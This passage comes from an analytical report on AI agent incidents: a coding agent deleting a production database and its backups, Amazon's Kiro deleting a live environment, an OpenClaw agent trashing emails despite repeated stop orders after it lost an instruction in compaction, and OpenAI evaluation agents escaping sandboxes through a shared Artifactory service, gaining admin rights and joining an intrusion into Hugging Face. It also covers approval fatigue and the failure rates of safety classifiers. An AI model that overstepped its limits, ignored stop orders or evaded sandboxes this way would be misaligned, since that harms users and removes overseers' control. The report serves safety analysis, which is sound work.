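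Investigators can rebuild the files in a sandbox with a harmless token and run the task many times. One Hacker News commenter suggested testing the model's explanation as a hypothesis this way. For example, if the agent deleted the volume because it did not know how Railway's volumes work, adding Railway's volume documentation to its instructions should make deletions rarer. If the deletion rate stays the same, ignorance was probably not the main cause.

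### How the parties divided the blame

Crane called the incident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup design, and put off the question of the model's responsibility. He noted that Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production environments. His most persuasive argument was that a system prompt is only advisory, so the limits that matter have to be in the API and the token system. But that argument also applies to PocketOS, which had relied on written rules while leaving a powerful token within the agent's reach. His post does not list this, or the age of his outside backup, among the failures.

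Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions. Nobody at PocketOS had granted it one, and Abdelwahab correctly wrote that the agent found it. Cooper's wording makes the customer look more deliberate than it was. Both sides had interests to protect. Crane had consulted lawyers, and Railway's post promoted its own tools for agents.

Many engineers on Hacker News blamed Crane for storing the token, failing to keep an independent backup and accepting no responsibility. Crane replied that PocketOS had followed Cursor's rules, believed its keys were protected and trusted the backups of a widely used hosting company. Some commenters sympathised because Cursor's advertising had given him reason to expect a hard limit. Others blamed Railway for letting one request delete both the data and its backups. The Daily WTF, a site about programming disasters,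 considered the poorly supervised agent only one part of the failure.

Railway bears most of the responsibility for the deletion being immediate, because it already had a 48-hour delay but had not applied it everywhere. PocketOS was responsible for the exposed token and for having no recent copy of its own. Cursor's share depends largely on whether Plan Mode was on. The model also chose a destructive remedy for a minor fault, which was unsound even though safeguards elsewhere were poor.

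### What changed afterwards

Railway extended the delay to its API. *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab wrote that the company had also delayed the deletion of their backups. The delay is the most useful change because it works regardless of the agent's reasoning or the token it used, though somebody has to notice the deletion in time. Crane noticed within minutes, but a company that lost a volume on Friday evening and didn't notice until Monday morning would be too late.

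On 15 May, Railway added point-in-time recovery for the database program Postgres. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* explains that the feature continuously copies a record of changes to separate storage, from which a customer can create a new copy of the database as it was at a chosen moment. The guide also recommends practising a restoration, which Grigorev now does every night.

Other measures have less bearing on this chain. Despite the title of Abdelwahab's post, the two "Guardrails" policies then available restricted public domain names and network connections, and would not have prevented the deletion. He also recommended Railway's own server for agents, where users log in through a browser and choose which projects to share. This would have removed the need to store a token on disk, but an old token left in a file would still have worked. Abdelwahab claimed that the server's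 fixed set of tools made it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but such a set can still include a tool that is harmful or does not work as expected. A Hacker News commenter reported losing a database after asking Railway's dashboard agent to enlarge a volume, though nobody else has confirmed this.

Tom's Hardware saw no statement from Cursor or Anthropic in the week after the deletion, and neither company appears to have announced a change in response to it since then. The new safeguards are Railway's, although Leib attributes them to Cursor.

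Railway's dashboard tokens still cannot be restricted to particular operations, which was the limitation that mattered most. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a single environment. A company might get round this by giving the agent its own user account with Railway's "Editor" role, which cannot delete services or projects. In mid-2026, a customer asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token that would keep an agent from deleting production data. The accepted answer was that Railway had none. It suggested Railway's server for agents and a written instruction to ask before doing anything destructive, although PocketOS's written rules had not prevented the deletion.

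## Inherited authority: Amazon's Kiro outage and the dispute over its cause

Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, already had the permissions of the engineer using it, whereas the PocketOS agent had to search for a powerful token. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026), Kiro decided in mid-December 2025 to delete and recreate part of a live system, and a tool for Amazon's cloud customers was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed the engineer's permissions and denied that the agent was at fault.

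### Three ways to give an agent authority

The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it act with all its user's rights. Nobody has to set anything up, and the agent can attempt any job the user could do. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions.

An agent can also use a service account, an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. Its rights stay the same whoever gives it a task, and administrators tend to make them broad enough for every possible task. The third option is a narrow grant for one task, which is safer but takes more work because someone has to decide what the task needs. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes rules for such grants that a company could add on top of its existing access policies. It treats a delegation as a contract with terms, whereas OAuth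 2.0, a common standard for giving one program access to another, represents it as a token that records the user's consent.

A right can be riskier when an agent inherits it from its user, even though no new right is created. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that human operators know their actions can affect their own future, which makes them more careful before anything goes wrong. When an AI system makes a mistake, the consequences fall on the people around it. A company may have let an engineer delete live systems because it expected the engineer to hesitate, and it cannot assume that an agent will.

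### The confused deputy

A program that acts on one party's requests using permissions granted by another can be misused without anyone breaking into it. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated code into a form the computer could run, was in a system folder. Staff wanted the compiler to save usage statistics there, so they let it write to any file in the folder, including the company's billing records.

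Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to keep them apart. Its code was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when staff gave the compiler the extra right. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because users had good reasons to send output to other folders and the list of sensitive files kept changing. The company added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

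Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, each of which identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would have a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply one for the output file. A user with no right to change the billing file could not supply a capability to write to it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical patching agent, which cleans up firewall logs for someone outside the IT group, is a confused deputy. Language models are especially prone to becoming confused deputies because they receive instructions and outside text together.

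### What a delegation should include

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a fuller set of rules. They argue that whoever delegates a task must also settle who has authority, who is responsible, where the limits are and what the task is meant to achieve. They would delegate a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If a task is too vague or takes too much work to check, the delegator should divide it into smaller parts until each has a suitable test.

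An agent's permissions should depend on the stakes. It could have standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but for high-stakes work it would receive access only when needed and for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. Tomašev and colleagues list deleting a database among the irreversible tasks that need stricter controls.

When an agent delegates part of its work, it should pass on only the rights that part requires. This is called privilege attenuation, and it covers operations as well as resources. Separate rules should control which rights an agent may pass on, because an agent can be competent to use a right without being able to judge who else should have it. If an agent starts behaving suspiciously, the system should cancel every token in the delegation chain.

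Each party also remains responsible for the whole task it accepted, including any part it delegated. Tomašev and colleagues propose adding "liability firebreaks" to long chains. At these points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human to renew its authority. An agent has no money of its own, so the first option works only if a company or an insurer covers its liability. The framework is a proposal that Tomašev and colleagues have not tested on working agents.

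An invented example shows how rights can shrink or grow. An engineer has six rights, because they can read, change and delete data in both a test system and a live one. The engineer asks a coding agent to correct a setting in the live system. That agent asks a second agent to find the cause of the fault, and the second asks a third to search the live system's records.

| Who has the task | All rights passed on | Only necessary rights passed on | Third agent uses a service account |
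|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Coding agent | 6 | 3 (read both systems, change live) | 3 |
| Second agent | 6 | 2 (read both systems) | 2 |
| Third agent | 6 | 1 (read live) | 12 |

The third column follows a simple rule. If Rₖ is the set of rights after hand-over k, and Nₖ is the set that the new task needs, then

Rₖ = Rₖ₋₁ ∩ Nₖ.

The symbol ∩ means the rights in both sets. The right to delete disappears at the first hand-over and cannot return. However, the rule depends on an accurate description of the task. If someone lists deletion among the rights needed to correct a setting, the agent keeps the right to delete.

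In the last column, the third agent's service account has the same six rights in this department's systems and in another department's, twelve in total. Its rights do not depend on those of the agent that called it. The second agent, which can only read, could therefore ask the third to delete the live system, and the third would be a confused deputy.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest enforcing the rule with "Delegation Capability Tokens", based on existing designs such as the macaroon. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a restriction before passing it on. The holder combines the restriction with the token's current signature to calculate a new one:

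sₖ = HMAC(sₖ₋₁, restriction k).

The HMAC calculation is practically impossible to reverse, so the next agent, which receives sₖ, cannot recover sₖ₋₁. It can therefore add restrictions but not remove them. The service that issued the token knows the original key, so it can repeat the calculation and check every restriction. The restrictions apply only to that token, so they would not stop an agent that finds another token in a file, as PocketOS's agent did.

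### The interruption of Cost Explorer

Kiro, which Amazon released in July 2025, writes code from specifications. Information about the December outage comes from the Financial Times report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter, and from a reply Amazon published the next day.

| Question | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Which service? | A system that shows customers their cloud costs | AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
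| For how long? | 13 hours | A "brief" interruption |
| What did Kiro do? | It chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | No comment in the published reply |
| Whose permissions did it use? | The engineer's | The cause was a "misconfigured role" |
| Was a second approval missing? | Yes, although engineers would normally need one | Peer review for production access is now mandatory |

An environment is the set of servers, settings and services on which a program runs. The Decoder reported that the affected region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon said that its computing, storage and database services kept working and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. The outage was far less serious than one in October 2025, which took many customers' apps and websites offline for 15 hours.

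Amazon publicly disputed other parts of the story, but not the 13-hour duration or the deletion, so both are probably accurate. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". This is amplified delegation, since Kiro received more authority than Amazon meant the engineer to have. Nobody has reported that an outsider misled Kiro or that Kiro mixed up two sources of authority, so Kiro was not a confused deputy.

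The evidence about the second approval is harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported that the engineers did not need one, "as would normally be the case", while Amazon listed mandatory peer review among the safeguards it added afterwards. Engineers may usually have asked a colleague although no system forced them to, or the faulty role may have let this engineer bypass a rule that applied to others. Amazon's internal review may show which is true, but the company has not published it.

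By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. A senior AWS employee said that the engineers had let the AI resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests that someone had switched the requests off or approved them without much thought. Even a careful answer would have come from the engineer whose permissions Kiro was using, not from a second person.

The same employee described two outages in recent months as "small but entirely foreseeable". The earlier outage involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", although it had told the Financial Times that both incidents were user error. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* resolves most of this contradiction with a later comment from an AWS spokesperson, who said the second event had happened elsewhere in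 Amazon.

Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked how many did. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes this as a requirement to use AI for 80% of the week's work, a much stricter demand than the Financial Times reported. The target may have encouraged engineers to give Kiro more freedom, but no published evidence connects it to the faulty role or the missing approval.

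### The retail outages of March 2026

Three months later, Amazon's shopping website had four serious failures in one week. In the longest, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, open their accounts or see prices for six hours, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports that Amazon lost 6.3 million orders because of this outage.

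Amazon confirmed that AI played a part in one of the incidents, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company added that AI had written none of the code involved and that AWS was not affected. It said the underlying cause was "unrelated to AI" because its own systems had let an engineer's mistake spread too far.

An internal document gave AI a larger role. According to Roytburg, it originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before staff met to discuss the outages. The deletion alone does not show whether the reference was wrong or merely embarrassing. Amazon's public account covers one week and the document covered several months, so the two do not directly contradict each other.

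Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Both statements can be true if the extra checks apply to all changes in those areas. Several engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

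In the March incident, the tool gave advice and the engineer made the change, so it was not a failure of delegation. Restricting the tool's permissions would not have prevented the mistake, but correcting the wiki or checking the advice might have. The tool was a but-for cause only if the engineer would not have made the same change without it. Someone searching the wiki by hand might have found the same outdated page and made that change anyway.

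### "User error" and "AI error"

Amazon's case for calling the December outage user error is that the "same issue could occur with any developer tool" or with manual work. Huang answers that the engineers had authorised Kiro to help with coding, and nobody had authorised it to judge that deleting a live environment was the right repair. A small fault tree accommodates both arguments:

- M: the engineer's role allows someone to delete the live environment without a second approval
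- K: Kiro chooses to delete it
- H: a person or an ordinary program deletes it

The outage is then

T = M and (K or H).

If the Financial Times is right, M and K were both true in December and H was not. Both pass the but-for test, because Kiro could not have deleted the environment with a correct role, and the faulty role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen differently. Amazon is right that M matters more for prevention, since it belongs to both minimal cut sets. But Kiro's choice could still have contributed to this outage even if a person could have caused a similar one.

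Amazon also made the stronger claim that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". That would be fair if agents and engineers were equally likely to delete a live environment during a repair. But if, to use invented numbers, an engineer did so in 1 of 10,000 repairs and an agent in 1 of 500, the same faulty role would be 20 times as likely to lead to a deletion when the agent used it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. A useful comparison would count such deletions in similar repairs by agents and by people with the same permissions.

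Kiro's choice may be less strange than it sounds. Engineers often rebuild cloud systems from configuration files, as the British Ministry of Justice did after its mistaken deletion, and deleting and recreating a test environment can be the quickest repair. Here it apparently took 13 hours. The important question is whether Kiro had any information that would have warned it, which its log would help to answer.

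Huang argues more broadly that companies check individual operations while harm builds up across many of them, so a user can approve every step without having authorised the result. This argument fits a long series of small changes better than the Kiro outage, which a rule against one operation, deleting a live environment, would probably have prevented. Huang also concludes from the DeepMind framework that an instruction without a formally specified outcome grants a licence instead of defining a task. Tomašev and colleagues are less strict, allowing open-ended delegation and accepting a human expert's judgement as a way to check the result.

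Much of the remaining dispute is about responsibility. Amazon specified that the "user" was an AWS employee, in a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*. Amazon employed the engineer, controlled the permissions and made the agent, so it was responsible for this outage whether the cause is called "user error" or "AI error". The label matters more when an outside customer uses Kiro, because "user error" then puts the fault with the customer rather than Amazon. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer that label.

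Calling the outage "user error" may also be unfair to the engineer. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little real control over the outcome is there mainly to take the blame. Amazon has not said who misconfigured the role. If an administrator did, and the engineer did not foresee the deletion, the engineer had little control. If the engineer knew about the extra permissions and told Kiro to proceed without asking, Amazon's description is much fairer.

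### The remedies

If Amazon's explanation is right, the remedies are tighter roles, peer review and staff training, which the company says it introduced. If Kiro's choice was the problem, Amazon should also test how often Kiro proposes deletion as a repair, and require it to report beforehand what will stop working and for how long. The engineer could then have seen an estimate of the outage, which lasted 13 hours, in time to choose another repair.

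A separate, narrower role for the agent would address both sides' accounts of the cause. It would have blocked the deletion even if the engineer's permissions were still wrong, and whichever repair Kiro judged best. An engineer who needed to delete a live environment could still do it personally or request temporary access for Kiro.

Peer review is less certain to help. Amazon describes it as review "for production access", which could mean that a colleague approves each change or only the engineer's access to the live system. If the colleague approves only access, Kiro could still delete an environment the reviewer had never thought about. Reviewing each change would be safer, provided the reviewer reads it, but one Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were coming to rely on AI so heavily that they had essentially stopped reviewing code.

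## Asking a person first: the deleted inbox and the record of human approval

Amazon responded to the Kiro outage by requiring a second person's review. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had already told her agent to check with her. In February 2026, she asked her OpenClaw assistant to suggest which emails it would archive or delete, and to do nothing until she replied, but it deleted more than 200 emails (TechBriefly, 2026).

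### From the test inbox to the real one

The agent had worked well for weeks on Yue's small test inbox. She then connected it to her real one with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on 23 February, she explained that the size of the real inbox triggered compaction and that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Every email an agent reads adds to the record of its work. When the record nears the limit, the software has a model summarise it, and the agent continues from the summary. This process is called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives anything left out of the summary.

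OpenClaw compacts conversations automatically by default. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, it summarises older messages, leaves recent ones intact and keeps the full history on disk. An investigator could use that history, but the model does not receive it on its next turn. Yue's instruction came before a very large number of emails, so it would have been among the older messages.

If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, the trial could not have revealed this problem, however many weeks it lasted. The task was worded almost the same way for the real inbox, but the agent had far more to read and its mistakes mattered. In a reply quoted by PC Gamer, Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said that the earlier success had made her overconfident.

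Yue attributes the deletions to compaction. Her explanation fits the facts, but the compaction summary would be better evidence because it would show whether her instruction was missing.

### The attempts to stop it

Yue's screenshot shows the agent running a command, which it labelled "Nuclear option", to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and she had to run to the Mac mini it was working on.

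The word "stop" on its own would probably have worked. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to it. The program recognises the word and halts the task, whether or not the model would understand or obey. But the program recognised only certain messages, and the model had to interpret anything else as ordinary text. PC Gamer found it odd that Yue had not tried the word alone and suggested the story might not be real, though it also acknowledged that people panic.

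OpenClaw version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the recognised phrases. These would cover two of her three orders, but the other is not among the examples in the release notes. A stop button would be safer because nobody would have to guess the right words.

### How often an instruction disappears

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the case with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Their agent could list, read and delete emails, and the user had asked it to suggest deletions without carrying them out. Once the record passed 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the software compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

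In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30. The instruction survived in only 25 of the summaries, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among those that had lost it. The deletion rates were therefore

- 28 / 75, or about 37%, where the instruction was missing
- 2 / 25, or 8%, where it had survived.

Losing the instruction made a deletion much more likely, but most agents that lost it still deleted nothing.

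When the researchers repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, using the same summaries and mailboxes, deletions occurred in 13 sessions instead of 30. This is a fairer comparison than the one with the period before compaction, because an agent that is still reading the inbox may have less reason to delete anything. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional and spam emails.

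*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar effect across seven models and 1,323 test runs. The violation rate rose from 0% to 30% after compaction. It was 38% in runs where the rule was lost and 0% where it survived. The effect was 8.3 times as large for an organisation's own policies as for firm safety norms. A model can learn general norms in training, but a company's private rule may exist only in the text that the software compacts.

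Wang, Zhang and colleagues also placed 15 hand-written constraints in long conversations and agent records. The compaction methods they tested kept only 17% of them on average. Retention was much higher in shorter records, reaching about 90% on one dataset at 10,000 tokens. Calling a constraint important raised retention from 24% to 38% in one set-up.

Stronger models also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93, because each summary was based on the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

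They then examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user constraints. The next summary preserved 81% of these, but the losses were uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without a record of a prohibition, though it may then break it. An agent can also recover much of what it was building by rereading its files, but a prohibition given in conversation may not be written down anywhere else. Lost rules do not explain every violation, since cheating in Salle and colleagues' programming tests began before the first compaction.

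### Keeping a rule outside the model

One remedy is to store rules separately and add them back after each compaction. Chen did this using about 47 tokens and found no violations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and maintain a list of constraints. The list kept over 90% of them, and a model that received it chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of two-choice questions.

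Yue's agent did something similar after the incident when, according to 3DTested, it edited its MEMORY.md, a file that survives compaction. OpenClaw also reminds an agent to save important notes before compacting. But the model still decides what is important, and it can edit the file, just as MJ Rathbun could edit its charter.

All these methods keep the rule in the model's context, but the model can still misread or break it. The Replit user's code freeze had the same weakness. A limit enforced outside the model, such as a credential that allowed reading mail but not deleting it, would have blocked the deletions whether or not the summary contained Yue's instruction.

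Yue wanted the agent to delete emails eventually, so a read-only credential would have left that work to her. A program could instead hold each deletion until she clicked a button. CoClaw, an anonymous site about OpenClaw, notes that separate documentation for a component called Lobster already described plans that wait for a user's approval before any tool runs. An approval step like this ensures that the request reaches a person, but that person still has to read it.

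### What people do with approval requests

Claude Code's manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. It also described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the acceptance rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

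A high approval rate is weak evidence that reviewers are careless. If only 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. You can find out whether reviewers are reading the requests by showing them one they should refuse.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid professional testers knew they were being studied but not what was being measured. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

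People may be more careful with their own code than in a test environment with nothing to lose, so 13.6% may be too low for ordinary work. Low stakes are a less likely explanation for the fall during the session, since the testers had little at stake at the beginning too. The fall also agrees with older research. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues in which people with an automated warning aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while people without one missed 3%. The article also cites a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on individual lines fell by 22%.

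Experienced users also choose to receive fewer approval requests. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. That share rose to over 40% by the 750th session. Over a similar span, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets these changes as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

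That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent if a person can see the problem in time and the stop command works. Yue was watching, but three orders to stop had no effect. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too fast for almost anyone to intervene. The study also found that 73% of tool calls from Anthropic's customers appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. This figure includes people who only watch, so it doesn't show how many actions somebody checked beforehand.

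Many users have weakened the checks in their settings. As of June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had allowed every command to run without approval, and another 43% had allowed any code in whole programming languages to do so, which in practice is nearly the same.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive terminal sessions now start in this mode. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. The human tester had refused only 6 of the commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked only to 943.

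The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but agents' real mistakes are often less obvious because the command would be fine if the user had asked for it. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history.

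Researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested this weakness with AmPermBench, a set of 128 scenarios that varied how specific the request was and how much the agent could damage. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode failed to block 115 of 142 actions that went too far, or 81%. Some of these actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets an agent edit files inside its project without review. Among the kinds of action the classifier does review, it missed 70% of those that went too far. The test used a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, so the current rate may be lower.

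Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when agents work with fewer interruptions. Its results still give good reason to doubt step-by-step approval, but they don't show that a classifier can decide what a vague instruction permits. The company itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they evidently read some questions more closely than others. They may have rejected those plans only because they preferred another approach, though, rather than because they noticed a danger.

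### An example with 100,000 requests

Suppose that an agent makes 100,000 requests and that 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, which makes 100. Reviewers approve 95% of everything they see, dangerous or not. The number of dangerous actions that go ahead is

100 × 0.95 = 95.

The reviewers refuse 5 dangerous actions and 4,995 safe ones. Only 1 refusal in 1,000 stops a dangerous action, so the agent's users would soon have good reason to ignore refusals or switch off the approval requests.

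Now suppose the company sends only irreversible steps for review. If these make up 0.8% of requests, the share Anthropic found among its customers' tool calls, there are 800. The result depends on how many of the dangerous requests are irreversible. Assume 80 are, and the other 20 can be undone.

| Arrangement | Requests reviewed | Irreversible harmful actions | Reversible harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
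| Review everything, approve 95% | 100,000 | 76 | 19 |
| Review irreversible steps, approve 95% | 800 | 76 | 20 |
| Review irreversible steps, refuse half of the dangerous ones | 800 | 40 | 20 |

Sending fewer requests prevents no additional harm if the reviewers behave as before. It saves 99,200 reviews but leaves one more mistake to undo. Any reduction in harm has to come from closer attention, and reviewers now have more time for each request. At ten seconds per request, reviewing everything takes about 278 hours. Spread over 800 requests, the same time allows almost 21 minutes for each. One request in ten is now dangerous, so reviewers also have a reason to look closely.

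Nobody has shown that reviewers would then refuse half of the dangerous requests. If they refused only 17%, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, about 66 of the 80 irreversible harmful actions would still go ahead. The company also needs a reliable way to tell which steps are irreversible. If its software wrongly labelled a tenth of the 80 as reversible, 8 would skip review. This mistake is easy to make, as Grigorev found when his nightly backups disappeared with the database.

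### Making mistakes reversible

A designer can make a dangerous step reversible instead of relying on a reviewer to refuse it. In the table, this moves harmful actions from the third column to the fourth. Someone still has to notice the harm and repair it, but nobody has to foresee it.

Delayed deletion does this for data. The 48-hour delay that Railway extended to its API is one example, and an email trash folder is another. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages in the trash for 30 days. The command in Yue's screenshot was to trash old emails, so her emails may have been much easier to recover than a deleted database. The delay means that a company has to pay to store data it no longer wants, and that private information stays on its servers after someone has asked to have it removed. An agent with permission to empty the trash can still delete the data permanently.

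A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. OpenClaw added one for its own software updates in a release dated 23 February, the day of Yue's post. It lists the planned changes without installing anything or restarting the program (OpenClaw, 2026). Yue had, in effect, asked for a dry run of the deletions, but only through an instruction that the agent could lose. Dry runs take extra time, and someone has to read the result, so long previews can cause the same fatigue as frequent requests. A preview can also go out of date. If Grigorev had previewed his `destroy` command before the agent unpacked the archive, he would have seen only duplicates. It is safest for the program to carry out exactly the list that the person approved, and to stop if anything has changed.

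Some steps have effects that no preview can show, such as how people will react to a published post. A staged release limits the damage by applying a change to a small part of the system first. The same OpenClaw release added an optional automatic updater that checks for test versions every hour but waits before installing stable ones. The wait varies between machines, so some users encounter a fault before others. Staging also delays useful changes, including security fixes, and the first users bear most of the risk. Someone has to monitor the first stage and be able to halt the rest.

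The first stage of a staged release has to resemble the later ones closely enough to reveal the fault. Yue started with a test inbox, but it was too small to do that. She could have added a stage in the real inbox, with a limit outside the model that paused the agent after ten deletions. The agent might still have lost her instruction, but it would have deleted only ten emails, and she wouldn't have had to step in to stop it.

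## Missed warnings: OpenAI's evaluation agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In mid-July 2026, about 700 of the agents OpenAI was running in an internal evaluation took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its safeguards for the evaluation to measure what its models could do. Unlike Summer Yue, who could not stop her agent with messages, OpenAI's staff could have stopped theirs at several points between May and July, but those who saw the early signs did not treat them as a reason to.

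The evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning. For that review, two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own handling of the incident, so they did not check its account of who knew what.

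The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox that was supposed to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a package storage service that OpenAI ran inside its own network. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without the filters that normally block hacking.

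### Notes on a shared service

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. The agent had no internet access, so the task was unintentionally impossible. It tried to reach the files through Artifactory, one of the few tools it had, but failed and accidentally left a file there. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a protein database deliberately left a note on Artifactory asking others to upload it. On 13 May, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same Artifactory credential.

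OpenAI does not report that any of its staff noticed these first notes. Either of two ordinary precautions could have ended the chain: checking that each task was possible with the tools provided, or giving each agent separate storage. Separate storage would have been more dependable, because OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task is solvable.

By 26 May, agents had found a way to the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from the message board. At around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission, the two behaviours that mattered most in July. OpenAI has not said whom the team told or whether the team tried to have the runs stopped. A rule requiring staff to report such behaviour to the people in charge of security could have ended the chain here, but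 OpenAI only began writing one after the intrusion.

During the delay, the research model was still in training in an environment where message boards and forbidden internet access were available and sometimes useful. OpenAI thinks the training reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made agents more likely to try Artifactory again in July.

### The alert that did not stop the run

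On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

This decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. ExploitGym exists to measure hacking, so a security alert during a run could suggest that the test was working. But the message board was not part of the test, which was supposed to keep the agents apart. No customer depended on the evaluation either, so pausing it would have done little more than delay it.

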